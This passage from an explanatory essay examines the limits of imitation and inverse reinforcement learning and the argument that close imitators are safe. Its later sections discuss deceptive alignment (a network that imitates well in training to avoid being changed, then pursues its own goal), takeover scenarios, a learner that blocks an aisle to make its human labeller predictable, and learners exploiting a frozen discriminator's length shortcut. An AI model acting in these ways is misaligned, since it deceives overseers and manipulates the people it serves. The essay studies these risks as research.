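| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
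| Only the runs of an expert who acts optimally | As above, and almost everything about states the expert never visits |
| Noisy comparisons between any two pieces of behaviour | Only the reward for impossible moves |

The road and the grass are an example of the third row. The reward for grass could be anything, as long as it isn't so high that the expert should have left the road. Comparisons, in the fourth row, can narrow this down. The learner can ask the expert one question, whether they would rather cross the grass in 6 steps or drive round in 12, and find out whether the penalty for grass is above or below 6. Recordings of driving on the road would never reveal this. In practice, comparisons are less informative than they appear in the table, because the result relies on an exact model of how often people misjudge a pair.

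### Preferences and mistakes

All these results assume that researchers know how experts turn preferences into actions. One common assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ and then acting as well as possible, and $\beta$ is how reliably the expert picks the better option. If $\beta=1$ and the reward depends only on the number of steps, the expert crosses the grass by mistake on 12 per cent of trips. If there is also a penalty of 100 for crossing the grass, this practically never happens. So if the expert never crosses the grass, that is evidence that the reward penalises crossing it.

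But that evidence depends on the assumed $\beta$. An expert with $\beta=5$ and no penalty for crossing grass would cross it about once in 22,000 trips, and so would an expert with $\beta=1$ and a penalty of 8. When the road closes, the first crosses the grass and the second usually takes the detour. Recordings of choices between paved routes of different lengths would distinguish them, provided both err in the assumed way.

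People's errors are less orderly than this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. They ask what a learner could infer if it knew a person's policy perfectly but nothing about how the person errs. They represent the person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that maps any reward to a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. The learner has to find $p$ and $R$ such that $p(R)=\pi$, where $\pi$ is the observed policy.

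Their first theorem is that every reward fits every policy $\pi$, because the planner could ignore its reward and always produce $\pi$. A cart driver on the road might want a short trip and plan well, or want the longest possible trip and plan terribly. Watching the driver in other environments doesn't help, because a bad enough planner could explain any behaviour there too. This ambiguity is worse than the one in the previous section, much of which would disappear if researchers could watch an optimal expert in enough different environments.

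Choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour doesn't identify the expert's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that reproduces the policy must contain about as much information as the policy itself, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. One combines a planner that always outputs the observed policy with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the expert does. Simplicity can't identify the direction of a preference either. If the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before planning, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, but the preferences attributed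 to the expert are the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation a sensible observer would give is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this with the intricacy of human biases and with disagreements between and within cultures about what counts as rational. Their notion of simplicity also depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one. The sign reversal doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify the expert's preferences.

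The paper concludes that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about likely goals and sensible behaviour that don't come from observation alone, because they regularly judge each other's preferences and often agree. Anyone who collects expert demonstrations already makes one such assumption, that the experts are good at the task. This is enough to rule out the driver who wants a long trip, but not to determine whether the grass charge is above 6.

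If researchers have to assume something about how experts err, they need to know how much a wrong assumption distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure this error on a scale from 0, where the inferred reward ranks all policies as the true reward does, to 1, where it ranks them in the opposite order. They found that a wrong value of $\beta$ does no harm, because it only rescales the inferred reward. A wrong discount factor, or a wrong model of how the environment responds to actions, is much more dangerous because, for the usual models of the expert, even a tiny mistake in either rules out any guarantee that the error is below 0.5.

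Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. An expert who slightly prefers the left of two routes might take it 50.25 per cent of the time, while one who slightly prefers the right might go left 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the recorded frequencies would make one expert look like the other.

These are worst cases over every conceivable reward, and Skalse and Abate say that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of them. The expert's preferences at that fork also matter least when the expert is nearly indifferent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the expert led to large errors in the inferred reward, but a less wrong model led to smaller ones. This suggests that better models of human error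 are worth building. The same paper proves that the assumption of a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no misspecification.

### What the expert knew and what the expert never had to decide

A recording shows what the expert did but not why. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Its method infers what a person, Alice, wants from the state in which she leaves a room. In one test, she has put one of two batteries into a toy train, which is still running. The method infers both that she wants the train to run and that she dislikes having batteries around, because the two preferences are nearly indistinguishable on this evidence. The mistake was harmless here because the robot put the other battery into the train. In a room without a train, a robot with the same inferred preferences might throw the batteries away.

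When an expert does a task well in every respect, the demonstrations don't show which properties matter most to the expert. For example, if an expert always builds block towers that are both tall and stable, the recordings don't show how much height the expert would give up for stability, because the expert never had to choose. Suppose the expert scores 1 on both properties and the distance weights them equally. A learner that scores 1 on height and 0.8 on stability is 0.2 away from the expert, and so is a learner with the two scores swapped. Both learners get the same reward, even though the expert might find one of them useless.

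Demonstrations also leave open which information the expert was responding to. Even when the recordings contain that information, a learner may rely on something else that correlates with it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of this *causal confusion*. A behavioural clone learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the clone learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after it has braked. A clone trained with the dashboard masked out drives well, although it has less information.

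De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the clone's observations in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Clones given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as clones without it, or never did. In Pong, the clone with the previous action predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better but scored worse in play. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Clones that could see the car's past positions predicted the expert better but had 6.5 collisions on average, compared with 3.4 for clones that could not, though both figures varied widely. Accuracy on unseen recordings is therefore a poor test for this fault.

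They train a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then search for the subset that the expert uses. To find it, they either ask the expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions or run the candidate policies and measure the true reward. Both methods use information from outside the recordings.

A learner that practises has some protection against the brake-light error. A learner making this error would never visit states in which the car is braking, while the expert visits many, so comparing their visits would reveal the difference. The protection is weaker when the expert reacts to something the learner can't observe. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the brake light as such a case, in which the hazard on the road is a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

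*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tests such cases in simulated mazes. In its main example, the expert controls a four-legged robot and knows which way its body is facing. The learner has only a compass, and gusts of wind disturb both the compass and the robot. In the recordings, an eastward gust may turn the needle east and also make the expert turn right, so the learner learns to turn right when the needle points east. When the wind changes, the learner steers into walls. Learners that did not account for this problem had success rates near zero.

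Tagor and colleagues use a diagram of causes and effects to decide which inputs the learner can safely rely on. In this example, the diagram excludes the compass. Restricting GAIL to the right inputs was not enough. It reached 85 per cent of the expert's performance in a medium maze but only 13 per cent in a large one, where it rarely explored far enough to learn the later part of the route. Two new methods that make better use of past experience reached about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate on average. These results are strong, but the researchers added the hidden causes to the simulation themselves and already had the diagram. A warehouse operator would have to supply that knowledge and might get it wrong.

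*GABRIL* (2025) goes beyond the usual recordings by using the demonstrator's gaze as a guide to what matters in an image. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) presents a method for learning which inputs a robot should attend to, and reports a success rate of only 2 per cent when the policy receives all of them. That figure is weak evidence of causal confusion, since the researchers suspect that too little training on the full set of inputs also contributed.

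### When the ambiguity matters

A defender of imitation can accept nearly all of this, because the learner doesn't need to know why the expert takes the road. An exact match earns the expert's reward under any objective that the recordings cover. More generally, Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm when all the rewards that fit the demonstrations would lead to the same outcome. Skalse and Abate also say that a reward used for imitation need not reflect the demonstrator's true intentions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't affect a perfect copy either, though such a copy repeats the expert's mistakes.

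This reply is right as far as it goes, but it stops working once the learner has to do something that the expert didn't.

Demonstrations most clearly leave the expert's preferences open in new environments. Shah and colleagues built a version of the road-and-grass environment with a vase far from any sensible route to Alice's goal. Their method gave almost no weight to broken vases, and the robot broke the vase on the way to a different goal.

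Even a small change in the environment can make a reward that fits the demonstrations misleading. In the earlier example, a move lands on a dry or a wet tile with equal probability. An inferred reward of 1,001 on the dry tile and −999 on the wet one averages 1, so it fits the expert's behaviour as well as the true reward of 1 on each tile. If the chance of a dry tile rises to 51 per cent, the inferred average rises to 21, while the true average stays at 1. Skalse and Abate prove that for any difference in how the environment responds to actions, however small, some reward that fits the demonstrations can rank policies in the opposite order to the true one. This problem requires a reward that depends on where an action leads, so a designer can rule it out by making the reward depend only on the current state and action. That restriction is safe only if the true objective has the same form,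 and it doesn't remove the separate problem that Skalse and Abate found when the discount factor changes.

The ambiguity also matters when the learner has different abilities from the expert. If the learner's cart is too wide for a gate on the road, the learner must choose between the grass and the detour even when the road is open. The expert's recordings are no more help with that choice than they would be if the road were closed.

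The last case is an imperfect match, which training nearly always produces. Suppose a learner takes the road on 19 trips out of 20 and crosses the grass on the other. Its average loss per trip is 0.1 if only steps count, but 5.1 if crossing the grass also carries a penalty of 100. The learner's behaviour, and therefore its distance from the expert, is the same in both cases.

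## The claim that a close imitator is a safe one

A learner can imitate experts imperfectly, cost them more than they would accept, and still never do anything disastrous. Some AI safety researchers see this as the main attraction of imitation. Their argument is short:

1. The people who gave the demonstrations would not do the catastrophic thing.
2. The learner does what those people would do.
3. Therefore the learner will not do the catastrophic thing either.

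Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, describes the appeal of imitation. A system that predicts what its user would do, and then does it, won't plot to take over the world unless the user would. This argument is also easy to understand, which is rare among safety arguments. Christiano nevertheless concludes that the approach is seriously flawed.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a narrower version of this claim, that an advanced supervised learner trained to imitate humans would very probably not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A learner that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. Since training pushes the learner towards being indistinguishable from humans,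 they think anyone who predicts the opposite has to give a plausible account of every step.

The second premise of the argument assumes that the learner can match what people do, that people's behaviour stays the same while the learner matches it, and that training produces an imitator rather than something that only resembles one on the recordings.

### What humans would and would not do

Cohen and Hutter's two facts about humans are not equally good evidence. Nobody has ever taken control of humanity, but nobody has ever been able to, so we have no examples of people who could have done it and declined. An imitator that acquired the means would be in a situation that no demonstration covers, like the cart driver whose road is closed. People's reluctance to accept extinction is better evidence, because it concerns what they want. Relying on it still requires extrapolation, though, and it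 doesn't rule out lesser disasters, since some people would probably take a great deal of power if they could.

An imitator may also be safe because it is too weak to do much harm. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the research organisation FAR AI, notes that imitation reaches its limit at around human performance. A system with human abilities would find it about as hard to take over the world as a human would. But this argument holds only while the limit does, and developers have strong reasons to get past it. Christiano suggests in one of his essays on Arbital that demonstrators could use AI systems, so that a learner imitating the human and AI together would far exceed human ability. He calls it an open question whether this would work. If it did, the case for safety would again depend on what the demonstrators want.

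The premise that demonstrators are safe also has to hold for the particular demonstrators and harm in question. Abbeel and Ng's driving learner faithfully copied a demonstrator who was trying to hit cars.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a formal version of the safety argument for an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can ask the demonstrator what to do. Its requests for help quickly become rarer. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the paper gives an upper bound on its probability when the imitator acts instead. If the event is dangerous, the bound makes the imitator relatively safe in that respect.

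A simpler bound follows from the definition of total variation distance. Let $d$ be this distance between the distributions of complete runs by the human and by the learner. If the human causes some event with probability $p$, the learner causes it with probability at most $p+d$. With $p=0$ and $d=0.001$, the event happens in at most one run in a thousand. With $d=0.95$, the bound rules out almost nothing. Christiano's main objection to imitation is that some learners can't avoid a distance this large.

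### A robot that can only be slow

In Christiano's example, a human teaches a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds in about 3 seconds on 95 per cent of trials, and the pile collapses on the other 5 per cent. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failures.

There are three possible outcomes: fast success, slow success and failure. The human never produces a slow success and the robot never produces a fast one, so their behaviour can overlap only in failure. The KL divergence from the robot's behaviour $R$ to the human's behaviour $H$ is

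$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,H)=\sum_x R(x)\ln\frac{R(x)}{H(x)}$$

If the robot always fails, the only term is $\ln(1/0.05)=\ln 20$, or about 3.0. If it ever succeeds slowly, the sum includes an outcome with $H(x)=0$, and the divergence is infinite. The table treats the two kinds of failure as identical and compares three robots under this and other measures:

| How often the robot fails | Chance that a robot trial and a human trial have the same outcome | Total variation distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | KL divergence, robot to human |
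|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | infinite |
| 5 per cent of trials | 0.25 per cent | 0.95 | 0.66 | infinite |
| Always | 5 per cent | 0.95 | 0.59 | 3.0 |

The robot that always succeeds is the worst imitator on every measure, and no robot is closer to the human than the one that always fails. Total variation alone doesn't single out constant failure, because any failure rate from 5 per cent upwards gives 0.95. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does, and this is the quantity that GAIL minimises when its discriminator is at its best. (The KL divergence in the other direction is no help, since it is infinite for every robot in the table.)

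The experts would want slow success, which the human never demonstrates. Christiano concludes that people shouldn't even want a guarantee that a learner with different abilities will do only what people would do. Such a learner's behaviour will depend on how its training handles a target it can't reach.

A different measure can reverse the ranking. Suppose the feature map records only whether the tower is standing at the end. The human averages 0.95, the slow robot 1 and the failing robot 0, so the slow robot is 0.05 away from the human and the failing one is 0.95 away. The slow robot could match the human perfectly by knocking over one tower in twenty. But choosing this feature map means deciding that speed doesn't matter, which is reasonable for toy blocks and wrong for a robot that has to catch something before it falls.

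The video game in which the learner wasted its time on stars it couldn't collect shows the same mismatch, with a classifier in place of a formula. In both examples the learner could have served the expert well, but training it to imitate led it to do something useless. Neither outcome is a catastrophe, but both break the safety argument. The learner is not doing what the human would do, so the argument's second premise is false and the bound on dangerous events no longer excludes much.

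### Ways round the mismatch

Christiano's most direct answer is to go back to maximisation. Designers could infer what the human wants and have the robot maximise that, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or have it maximise a person's rating of how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Either should favour slow success over constant failure. He calls this a sensible response and the only one researchers really understand, but he would like to avoid the problems that come with maximisation. Returning to maximisation also gives up the argument that a close imitator is safe, since a system that maximises an inferred goal may pursue it in ways no human would.

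His other answer keeps imitation as the target and changes the demonstrations. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposes that the human do the task in a way the learner can copy. In the proposed game, a human and an AI system each attempt the task, and a classifier guesses which of them produced each attempt. The AI tries to pass for the human. The human tries to pass for the AI, but must always complete the task. In the block example, the human would learn to take 10 seconds, and the robot could then succeed while matching the demonstrations.

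In the star game, the human first has to find out that stars are the problem. This may be easy to see from the weights if the classifier is a weighted sum of features, but it is harder if the human and the AI move through the game differently. Christiano suggests that the human could then steer an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to this point", so that the recorded movements are ones an AI can produce.

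The procedure can teach only what Christiano calls the intersection of the human's and the AI's abilities. If the human can move only by walking and the AI only by crawling, the procedure can't teach the AI to move at all. The classifier must also be able to tell success from failure, and the human has to understand what it responds to, either from detailed feedback or because the model is easy to inspect. Christiano thinks researchers already do something similar informally, by choosing tasks that current systems can do and demonstrating them in ways those systems can copy.

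The scheme's important safety feature is that only the human chooses how to achieve the task. The AI is rewarded for passing as human, never for a result in the world. Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. If the classifier can recognise catastrophic consequences, it can also treat them as a sign that the AI acted, which gives the AI a reason to avoid them. This extra protection depends on how good the classifier is, and the AI is trained to fool it. Christiano presents the scheme as a partial solution with many unsolved difficulties.

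*When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which the robot can do more than the demonstrator. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may be able to move it along only one axis at a time, so the recordings are slow and jerky, and an imitator would copy the slowness. The paper's method instead assumes that the demonstrators were heading for the right goal and uses the recordings only to measure progress towards it.

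Li and colleagues' method trains a network to estimate how near each state is to the goal. A recorded expert state with $n$ steps left has the value $\delta^n$, where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward for a move is the increase in this value. States that no expert visited are harder to value. An earlier version of the method pushed all their values towards zero, which discouraged the robot from trying shortcuts. The newer version evaluates the network several times with random parts switched off, and counts a state's estimate as reliable if the results vary less than they do on the most uncertain expert state. It then fills in the values between two reliable states on the same run.

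Suppose $\delta=0.9$ and a robot leaves the expert's path at a state 10 steps from the goal, then rejoins it four moves later at a state 2 steps from the goal. The three states in between receive $0.9^8$, $0.9^6$ and $0.9^4$, or 0.43, 0.53 and 0.66. Each move along the shortcut now earns a reward, and the shortcut replaces eight of the expert's steps with four.

In a simulated maze, the researchers limited the demonstrator to a tenth of the robot's acceleration range. They then trained learners that had the full range:

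| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Actions outside the demonstrator's range |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' method | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| GAIL | 69 per cent | 71 per cent |
| GAIL comparing only changes of state | 51 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Behavioural cloning | 12 per cent | 69 per cent |

The version of GAIL that compared only changes of state left the demonstrator's range on every move and still failed about half the time, so leaving that range was evidently not enough. In this maze, the new method was only slightly faster than the earlier progress-based method, taking 100 steps per run against 113. On a real robot arm, the new method took 12 seconds to pick up and place an object, while the cloned policy took 100. The paper calls this ten times faster, but it is about eight times faster.

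These results are good evidence that a learner can benefit from demonstrations without copying them. Li and colleagues point out that the method needs a clear goal state, which many tasks lack. It also assumes that the demonstrator's limits had no purpose, but the simulated limits represent situations in which people restrict a robot for safety and reliability. A reward for progress does not distinguish a driver who goes slowly because the joystick is clumsy from one who goes slowly because there are people nearby. The method solves the block problem by dropping the rule that the learner should do only what humans do.

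### A target that the learner can move

Even if the learner can match people perfectly, the safety argument depends on their behaviour staying the same. If the learner can influence the people it imitates, it could improve the match by changing how they behave.

*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a post from FAR AI, is mainly about systems that learn to exploit "helpers", the models used to train or check them. It gives rough ratings to several training methods. Imitation learning, such as behavioural cloning, is rated low for the incentive to exploit a helper and low-to-medium for overall risk. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward, including inverse reinforcement learning, is rated high on both. The ratings are subjective, as the post says, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. An imitator is trained only to match a set of recordings, and the nearest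 thing to reward hacking is fitting them too closely, which is fairly harmless.

A reader of the post asked about a possible exception, in which an imitator that acts in the world accepts a worse match for a while, in order to install surveillance or make people more predictable, and then imitates them better afterwards. The reply was that this depends on the training. In behavioural cloning on a fixed dataset, the plan doesn't help. The recorded people didn't install cameras, so training penalises the learner for giving that action a high probability, and changing people later doesn't change the recordings. But a learner rewarded for doing what a human labeller chooses now, in the same situation, would gain from making the labeller's choices easier to predict.

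Suppose a labeller sends the cart down the left aisle 60 per cent of the time and down the right aisle otherwise, with no pattern the learner can detect. The learner gets one point each time it makes the same choice. If it doesn't interfere with the labeller, its best strategy over 100 decisions is always to go left, which scores 60 points on average. Now suppose it can use 10 decisions, scoring nothing, to block the right aisle with pallets. The labeller can then only choose left, so the learner's measured similarity rises to 90 points.

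The reply added that a learner would find it hard to discover such a strategy by trial and error, since it has to do worse before it does better. A learner that understood its situation and how its reward worked probably could find it. Cloning isn't completely exempt either, because a cloned system might acquire an aim during training to resemble the people currently around it. It would then have a reason to influence them, even though its training never rewarded this.

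GAIL is on the safer side of this line if the recordings are fixed, because the learner's actions can't alter the discriminator's expert data. The protection weakens if the developers keep adding demonstrations by people who work alongside the learner. Christiano's meeting-halfway scheme changes the human's behaviour on purpose, but when the system calls on the human for a demonstration, it pauses before the AI's chosen action takes effect, and the human doesn't see that action. The AI also chooses its action to do well in that round only, so under these rules it gains nothing by making people more predictable in later rounds.

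### Planners inside imitators

David Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) questions the remaining assumption, that training on human behaviour produces only an imitator. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to predict their decisions well should come to contain something like their planning process. It is unlikely to learn that process exactly, so it might become a planner with slightly different aims or limits, and a competent planner with the wrong aims could be dangerous. For example, a human might plan only a limited time ahead, and the model might learn the same kind of planning without that limit. This resembles Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong discount factor can ruin an inferred reward.

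Krueger also lists reasons why the problem may not be serious. Mistakes in copying a human could be fairly harmless, and designers could choose models that are unlikely to contain planners. He says he is very uncertain how much the issue matters.

Cohen and Hutter restate the objection in a stronger form: "achieve the goal optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve the goal as a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations will choose it. They reply that the data refute this explanation, because a planner that took over the world to secure its goal would behave unlike any person in the recordings, including people who work very hard. They think the objection conflates two kinds of competence. The learner could confuse ordinary diligence with human behaviour, and unlimited optimisation is dangerous, but no kind of competence is both dangerous and similar enough to human behaviour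 to be confused with it.

If the recorded actions happen to be optimal in a few situations, a model could plan optimally in those situations and predict humans everywhere else. Cohen and Hutter consider such a model needlessly complicated compared with one that predicts humans throughout. People also couldn't deliberately assemble a dataset containing only optimal actions, since they can't generally recognise them.

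This is a strong reply to the claim that an advanced learner would settle on unlimited planning, but it is less decisive about the smaller errors in Krueger's example. Recordings of one-day tasks may not reveal whether the person would have planned differently over ten years, so a learner could keep a wrong time horizon however much of this data it saw. The order of learning may also matter, because a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits people place on planning. This intermediate stage is probably harmless in a clone that acts only after training on its fixed dataset, but it might not be in a learner that acts during training.

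In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe*, one reader argued that even a fairly simple discriminator would distinguish the imitator from the human if the imitator tried to seize control of the laboratory by force. For subtler methods, the reader thought the discriminator might need access to the imitator's internal workings. Krueger answered that he didn't expect anyone to achieve indistinguishable imitation with an idealised discriminator in time, and that he was concerned about the systems people would actually build.

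#### Hidden goals in a predictor

Cohen and Hutter also answer several other objections about a part of the learner that pursues its own goal. One, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that the part directing the learner's attention might seek control over humanity. The argument is that good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about, these choices serve the goal of predicting accurately, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with such control.

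Their answer depends on what this part would believe about its own actions. To choose between actions, it needs a model of their consequences. A simple model covers only the computation that produces the prediction. A more complicated one also covers effects on the rest of the world through the hardware. Until the computation finishes, nothing the part does has ever had a visible effect outside it, so both models fit its experience equally well, and it has no reason to take the complicated one seriously. It must know a lot about the world to predict people, but it may have no idea that its own choices could affect the world.

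Yudkowsky has also argued that a system that can simulate people reasoning about how to reach their goals must be able to reason this way itself. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that it is dangerous. A planning routine takes in a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what they do, and it produces a plan. To predict how a person would go about manufacturing computers, the learner might use such a routine to work out which emails the person would send, but the routine doesn't send them. Any emails the learner does send are the ones it predicts the person would have sent.

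The most discussed of these objections, *deceptive alignment*, comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A part of the network with its own goal might realise that it is in training and imitate well so that training does not change it. It would then pursue that goal once the system is deployed. Cohen and Hutter note that the original paper's examples concern reinforcement learning, so they have to construct the version for imitators themselves.

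They reply first that the deceptive part would need to believe that it belongs to a program that persists after the next training update, and that nothing about predicting human actions requires this belief. Second, they argue that the deceptive part would do no useful work, because some other part of the network has to compute what a human would do and the deceptive part only approves the answer. A component that approved every answer would do just as well, so training should tend to replace the deceptive part or put its parameters to better use.

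Cohen and Hutter admit that the second reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the deceptive part shares all its parameters with the part that predicts humans, the separation is less clear, though they expect the same pressure to apply. They offer no experiments, only arguments about what training ought to favour. These arguments make the objection less likely to be right, but they don't settle how a particular network would turn out.

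#### Mistakes about where the data come from

In the two other objections, the learner predicts accurately, but its model of what it is predicting is wrong. Christiano imagines a predictor that considers a great many explanations of its data, including one in which intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting it. These beings hope that a predictor will simulate them, so that they can slip in a well-timed error that serves their own interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world out of all the important worlds they might imitate, so an explanation that picks out our world directly, without the beings, is simpler. They add that if the explanation with the beings were the better one, we ought to believe it about our own experience. Christiano thinks only that his argument may be right about the systems people will build.

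The other case comes from a story by Gwern Branwen, in which a text-predicting system treats its recent output as the early history of a superintelligent AI and continues the story to its end. Cohen and Hutter doubt that this would happen unless someone arranged it. Even then, the system would be imitating a human author, who can write that a fictional AI takes over a fictional world but doesn't know how to take over the real one. This argument is convincing about extinction but less reassuring about smaller harms, because a human author knows how to write a threatening email, and a system with access to an email account could send it.

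### Predicting the expert and maximising a score

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation by supervised learning. They contrast it with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent, rather than as human-like, as possible. They want regulators to restrict the spread of those agents. A learner that maximises a learned distance reward fits neither description, because it is rewarded for being like the experts but is trained by reinforcement learning.

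The two kinds of training differ in what the learner's own actions can affect. Behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

over the recorded pairs of situation and action. The learner's actions appear nowhere in this sum. Reinforcement learning on a similarity score $r$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

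where the situations are those that the learner brings about. An action can pay off by leading to situations where high scores are easy to get.

Even with a single decision and no errors in the score, minimising logarithmic loss and maximising a similarity score can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the expert goes left on 70 per cent of trips and right on 30 per cent. The logarithmic loss is lowest when the learner goes left with probability 0.7. Now suppose each action's similarity score is fixed at its share of the expert's choices, 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. A learner that matches the expert's proportions scores $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$ on average, while one that always goes left scores 0.7, even though it imitates the expert less well.

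This difference also removes part of Cohen and Hutter's defence. Their reply to the first hidden-goal objection relied on a predictor whose choices have no visible effect outside its computation. A reinforcement learner constantly observes the effects of its actions, and its reward depends on them. If it matched the experts exactly, its training method would make no difference to its behaviour in the situations they covered. Without an exact match, an argument that predictors are safe doesn't show that a similarity maximiser is safe.

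Many practical systems combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is a purely predictive model. The argument that imitators are safe applies to that predictive model, and it extends to the finished system only as far as the penalty keeps the system close to the model.

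## How a learner exploits a distance that stays fixed

Training a learner to maximise a similarity score causes trouble if the scoring function never changes. Suppose researchers train a discriminator to distinguish the experts' recordings from a sample of the learner's early behaviour, then freeze it. It may separate those two groups almost perfectly. But the learner then moves towards whatever behaviour scores highest, which may appear in neither group. The discriminator can score such behaviour only by extrapolating.

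### Why an accurate classifier can be a bad target

A frozen discriminator is a poor target even if it makes no errors at all. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, study language models that learn to imitate a stronger model from its written responses. They show that the best possible score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

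$$r^*(x,y)=\ln\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $\tau$ is how often the expert gives that response, $q$ is how often it occurs in the learner's sample, and $c(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt. The score therefore depends on which learner behaviour went into the fit.

In the example, the expert gives response A 80 per cent of the time and response B otherwise, while the learner starts by giving A only 20 per cent of the time. A then scores $\ln 16$, or about 2.8, more than B. If the score stays fixed, this advantage doesn't shrink as A becomes more common, so the learner gets the highest score by always giving A, which overshoots the expert's 80 per cent. Refitting the discriminator when the learner gives A 95 per cent of the time would make B score about 1.6 more than A.

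The formula doesn't determine a score for a response that appears in neither sample, because both frequencies are zero. The score then depends on the classifier's form. If the experts' responses are a little longer than the learner's, a classifier with a positive weight on length will give an even higher score to a response ten times as long.

Such errors are hard to detect with an ordinary accuracy test. If one response in a thousand gets far too high a score, the classifier's average accuracy barely changes, but a learner that maximises the score will make that response common. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports such a case, with a teacher model's signal as the reward. The researchers sorted a model's initial responses into ten groups by how strongly the teacher's signal favoured them. In one setting, the favoured responses were more often correct, but in another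 they included a few very long, mechanically repetitive ones, which were rare at first and became more common because of training. The pattern recurred with two other teachers.

### Eight features and a length shortcut

The clearest test of a frozen discriminator against a refitted one comes from Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers:

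- a helpfulness rating and a harmlessness rating, both given by another language model
- the shares of the text that belong to each of five topics, which a statistical method finds in the responses
- the length in tokens (words or pieces of words), divided by 2,048

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these eight features, their squares and all their pairwise products, so it has 44 weights and a constant. Each response gets a single reward, $\log D$.

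OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. The learner was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. In the main comparison, the researchers first trained it on the demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, the language-model form of behavioural cloning. They then ran 1,250 steps of reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. They froze the discriminator after its initial fit in one run and kept refitting it on recent responses in the other.

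They used *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to track how well the discriminator separated experts from the learner. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen expert response scores higher than a randomly chosen response from the learner. Suppose two expert responses score 0.6 and 0.4, and two of the learner's score 0.5 and 0.3. The expert response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means that expert responses always score higher, and 0.5 means that the score cannot separate the groups. Below 0.5, the learner's responses usually score higher than the experts'.

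| Measure | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| AUC on held-out prompts, near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Distance from expert lengths, adult audience | 948 tokens | 174 tokens |
| Distance from expert lengths, child audience | 987 tokens | 133 tokens |

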